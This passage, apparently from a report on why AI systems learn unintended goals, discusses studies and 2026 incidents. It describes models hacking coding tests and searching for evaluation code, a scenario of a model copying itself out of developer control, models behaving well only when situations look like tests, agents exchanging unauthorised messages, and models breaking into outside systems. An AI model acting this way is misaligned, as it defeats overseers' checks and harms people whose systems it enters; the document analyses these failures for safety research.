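where h₁ is the hack rate when it considers doing so and h₀ the rate when it does not. Suppose that training lowers h₁ from 40 to 30 per cent and leaves h₀ at 2 per cent, but also moves p to 50 per cent, because half of the training answers discuss the tests. The result depends on where the model started:

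| Model (all numbers invented) | p before | Hack rate before | Hack rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom considers gaming the tests | 10% | 5.8% | 16% |
| Usually considers it | 90% | 36.2% | 16% |

The researchers saw both patterns when they trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often before this training. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. A commenter on the post offers a similar explanation. Testing it properly would require training a model on the programs without the reasoning, which the researchers agree would be valuable.

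The experiment is also limited to one kind of coding problem and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers trained the model to imitate selected answers instead of using RL. They say this mechanism almost certainly does not explain why leading models cheat. But the experiment does show that correct labels on final answers are not always enough to prevent cheating.

The case does not fit easily into either side of the CoinRun dispute. ariana_azarbal and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization because the training and test problems came from the same distribution, so no kind of problem was missing from training. A commenter replies that the distribution still shifted, because the researchers filtered out hacks in training but not in testing. Both are right, because the problems did not shift but the training answers were not a representative sample of what the model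 would write.

Under the reward-only definition, the specification was sound because the labels were correct. Under the broader definition, the data were at fault. Moving the coin during training helped in CoinRun, but adding more varied problems would not obviously help here. The developers would have to change the reasoning in the training answers or the prompts that accompany them. One option Shah considers is that good feedback must reward the right answer for the right reasons, and by that standard the labels were also flawed.

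### Broader training data

More varied training is the obvious remedy for failures caused by narrow training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists more diverse training environments among the promising directions. Seth Herd worked out what this could mean for language models in *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026).

Herd explains his proposal using an object-recognition network. If it has seen forks with three and five tines, it will probably recognise one with four, because four lies between the numbers it was trained on. It is less likely to recognise a fork with six tines, and less likely still to recognise a two-tined wooden fork seen from below. He thinks training a chatbot on small tasks and hoping its good behaviour extends to running the world is like expecting the network to recognise the wooden fork.

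He therefore wants developers to train models directly on high-stakes decisions. In one of his examples, a user argues convincingly that the model must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model recognises that it could influence the people around it to run the world in ways that almost everyone would prefer. Developers would generate many versions of each scenario and vary irrelevant details, such as length and setting, so that the model learns what matters in the decision.

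These scenarios have no obvious correct score, unlike a CoinRun level with the coin moved. Somebody has to decide whether the model should ever steer people towards a better world, and the grader has to recognise a good answer. Herd says that developers must think carefully about how they want a model to handle such borderline cases. Broadening the data in this way requires developers to make new choices about the reward.

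Herd doubts that his proposal would be enough by itself. He expects that a model that reasons well would conclude it was mistaken about its goals if most of its training rewarded ruthless power-seeking and a final stage taught it to call itself a helpful assistant. In the discussion, he adds that training for honesty might only teach a model to be honest when someone can check.

A commenter objects that, as they understand it, Anthropic had already tried something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became better at recognising tests. Herd agrees that the attempt seems to have backfired and suggests that more varied scenarios might help. If the scenarios look artificial, a model can earn full reward by behaving well only when a situation looks like a test. Their artificial appearance then works like the digit that marked every training input in the thought experiment from the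 discussion of Wentworth's post. Adding more artificial-looking scenarios would not separate this policy from one of behaving well in every situation.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested a different way of broadening the data. *Midtraining* is a stage between a model's initial training on text and its later reinforcement learning. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about AI systems that choose the aligned action, and the second on the same number of documents about systems that choose the misaligned action. The third skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

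On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version trained on aligned examples did best and the one trained on misaligned examples did worst, as expected. The gap was smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly less like the documents. In chat tests, both versions with extra documents did at least as well as the version without them, and on one benchmark the version trained on misaligned examples did best. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

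OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment in any form may make it more prominent to the model and so help the model learn good behaviour more efficiently in later training. It also warns that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that the documents might make a model better at recognising tests. The study does not directly test Herd's proposal, because its models read stories about decisions and did not receive rewards for making decisions. But it gives a reason to test models trained on any broadened training set in situations that look quite unlike that set.

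### Causes that developers found after real incidents

In 2026, after models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, two developers looked for causes in their own training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the incident to cheating. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the tests. Reinforcing the cheating was a fault in the rewards, whether the fix is to change the graders or the environments.

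Agents that were supposed to work separately also found ways to exchange messages. OpenAI believes this began as a generalization from tasks where it allows agents to work together. This part looks more like CoinRun, since cooperation was right in those tasks. But the most serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during training, so rewards may have strengthened a habit that began as misgeneralization. The incident would therefore count as both misspecification and goal misgeneralization.

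In a September 2026 assessment of four incidents, Anthropic searched its training data for the source of what it calls biased reasoning but found no definitive root cause. The clearest case was Claude Mythos 5, which kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Biased reasoning appeared in some RL runs but did not become more common as training continued, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it.

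Anthropic did not know what caused the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment environments to training reduced it on a held-out evaluation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for behaviour on real systems.
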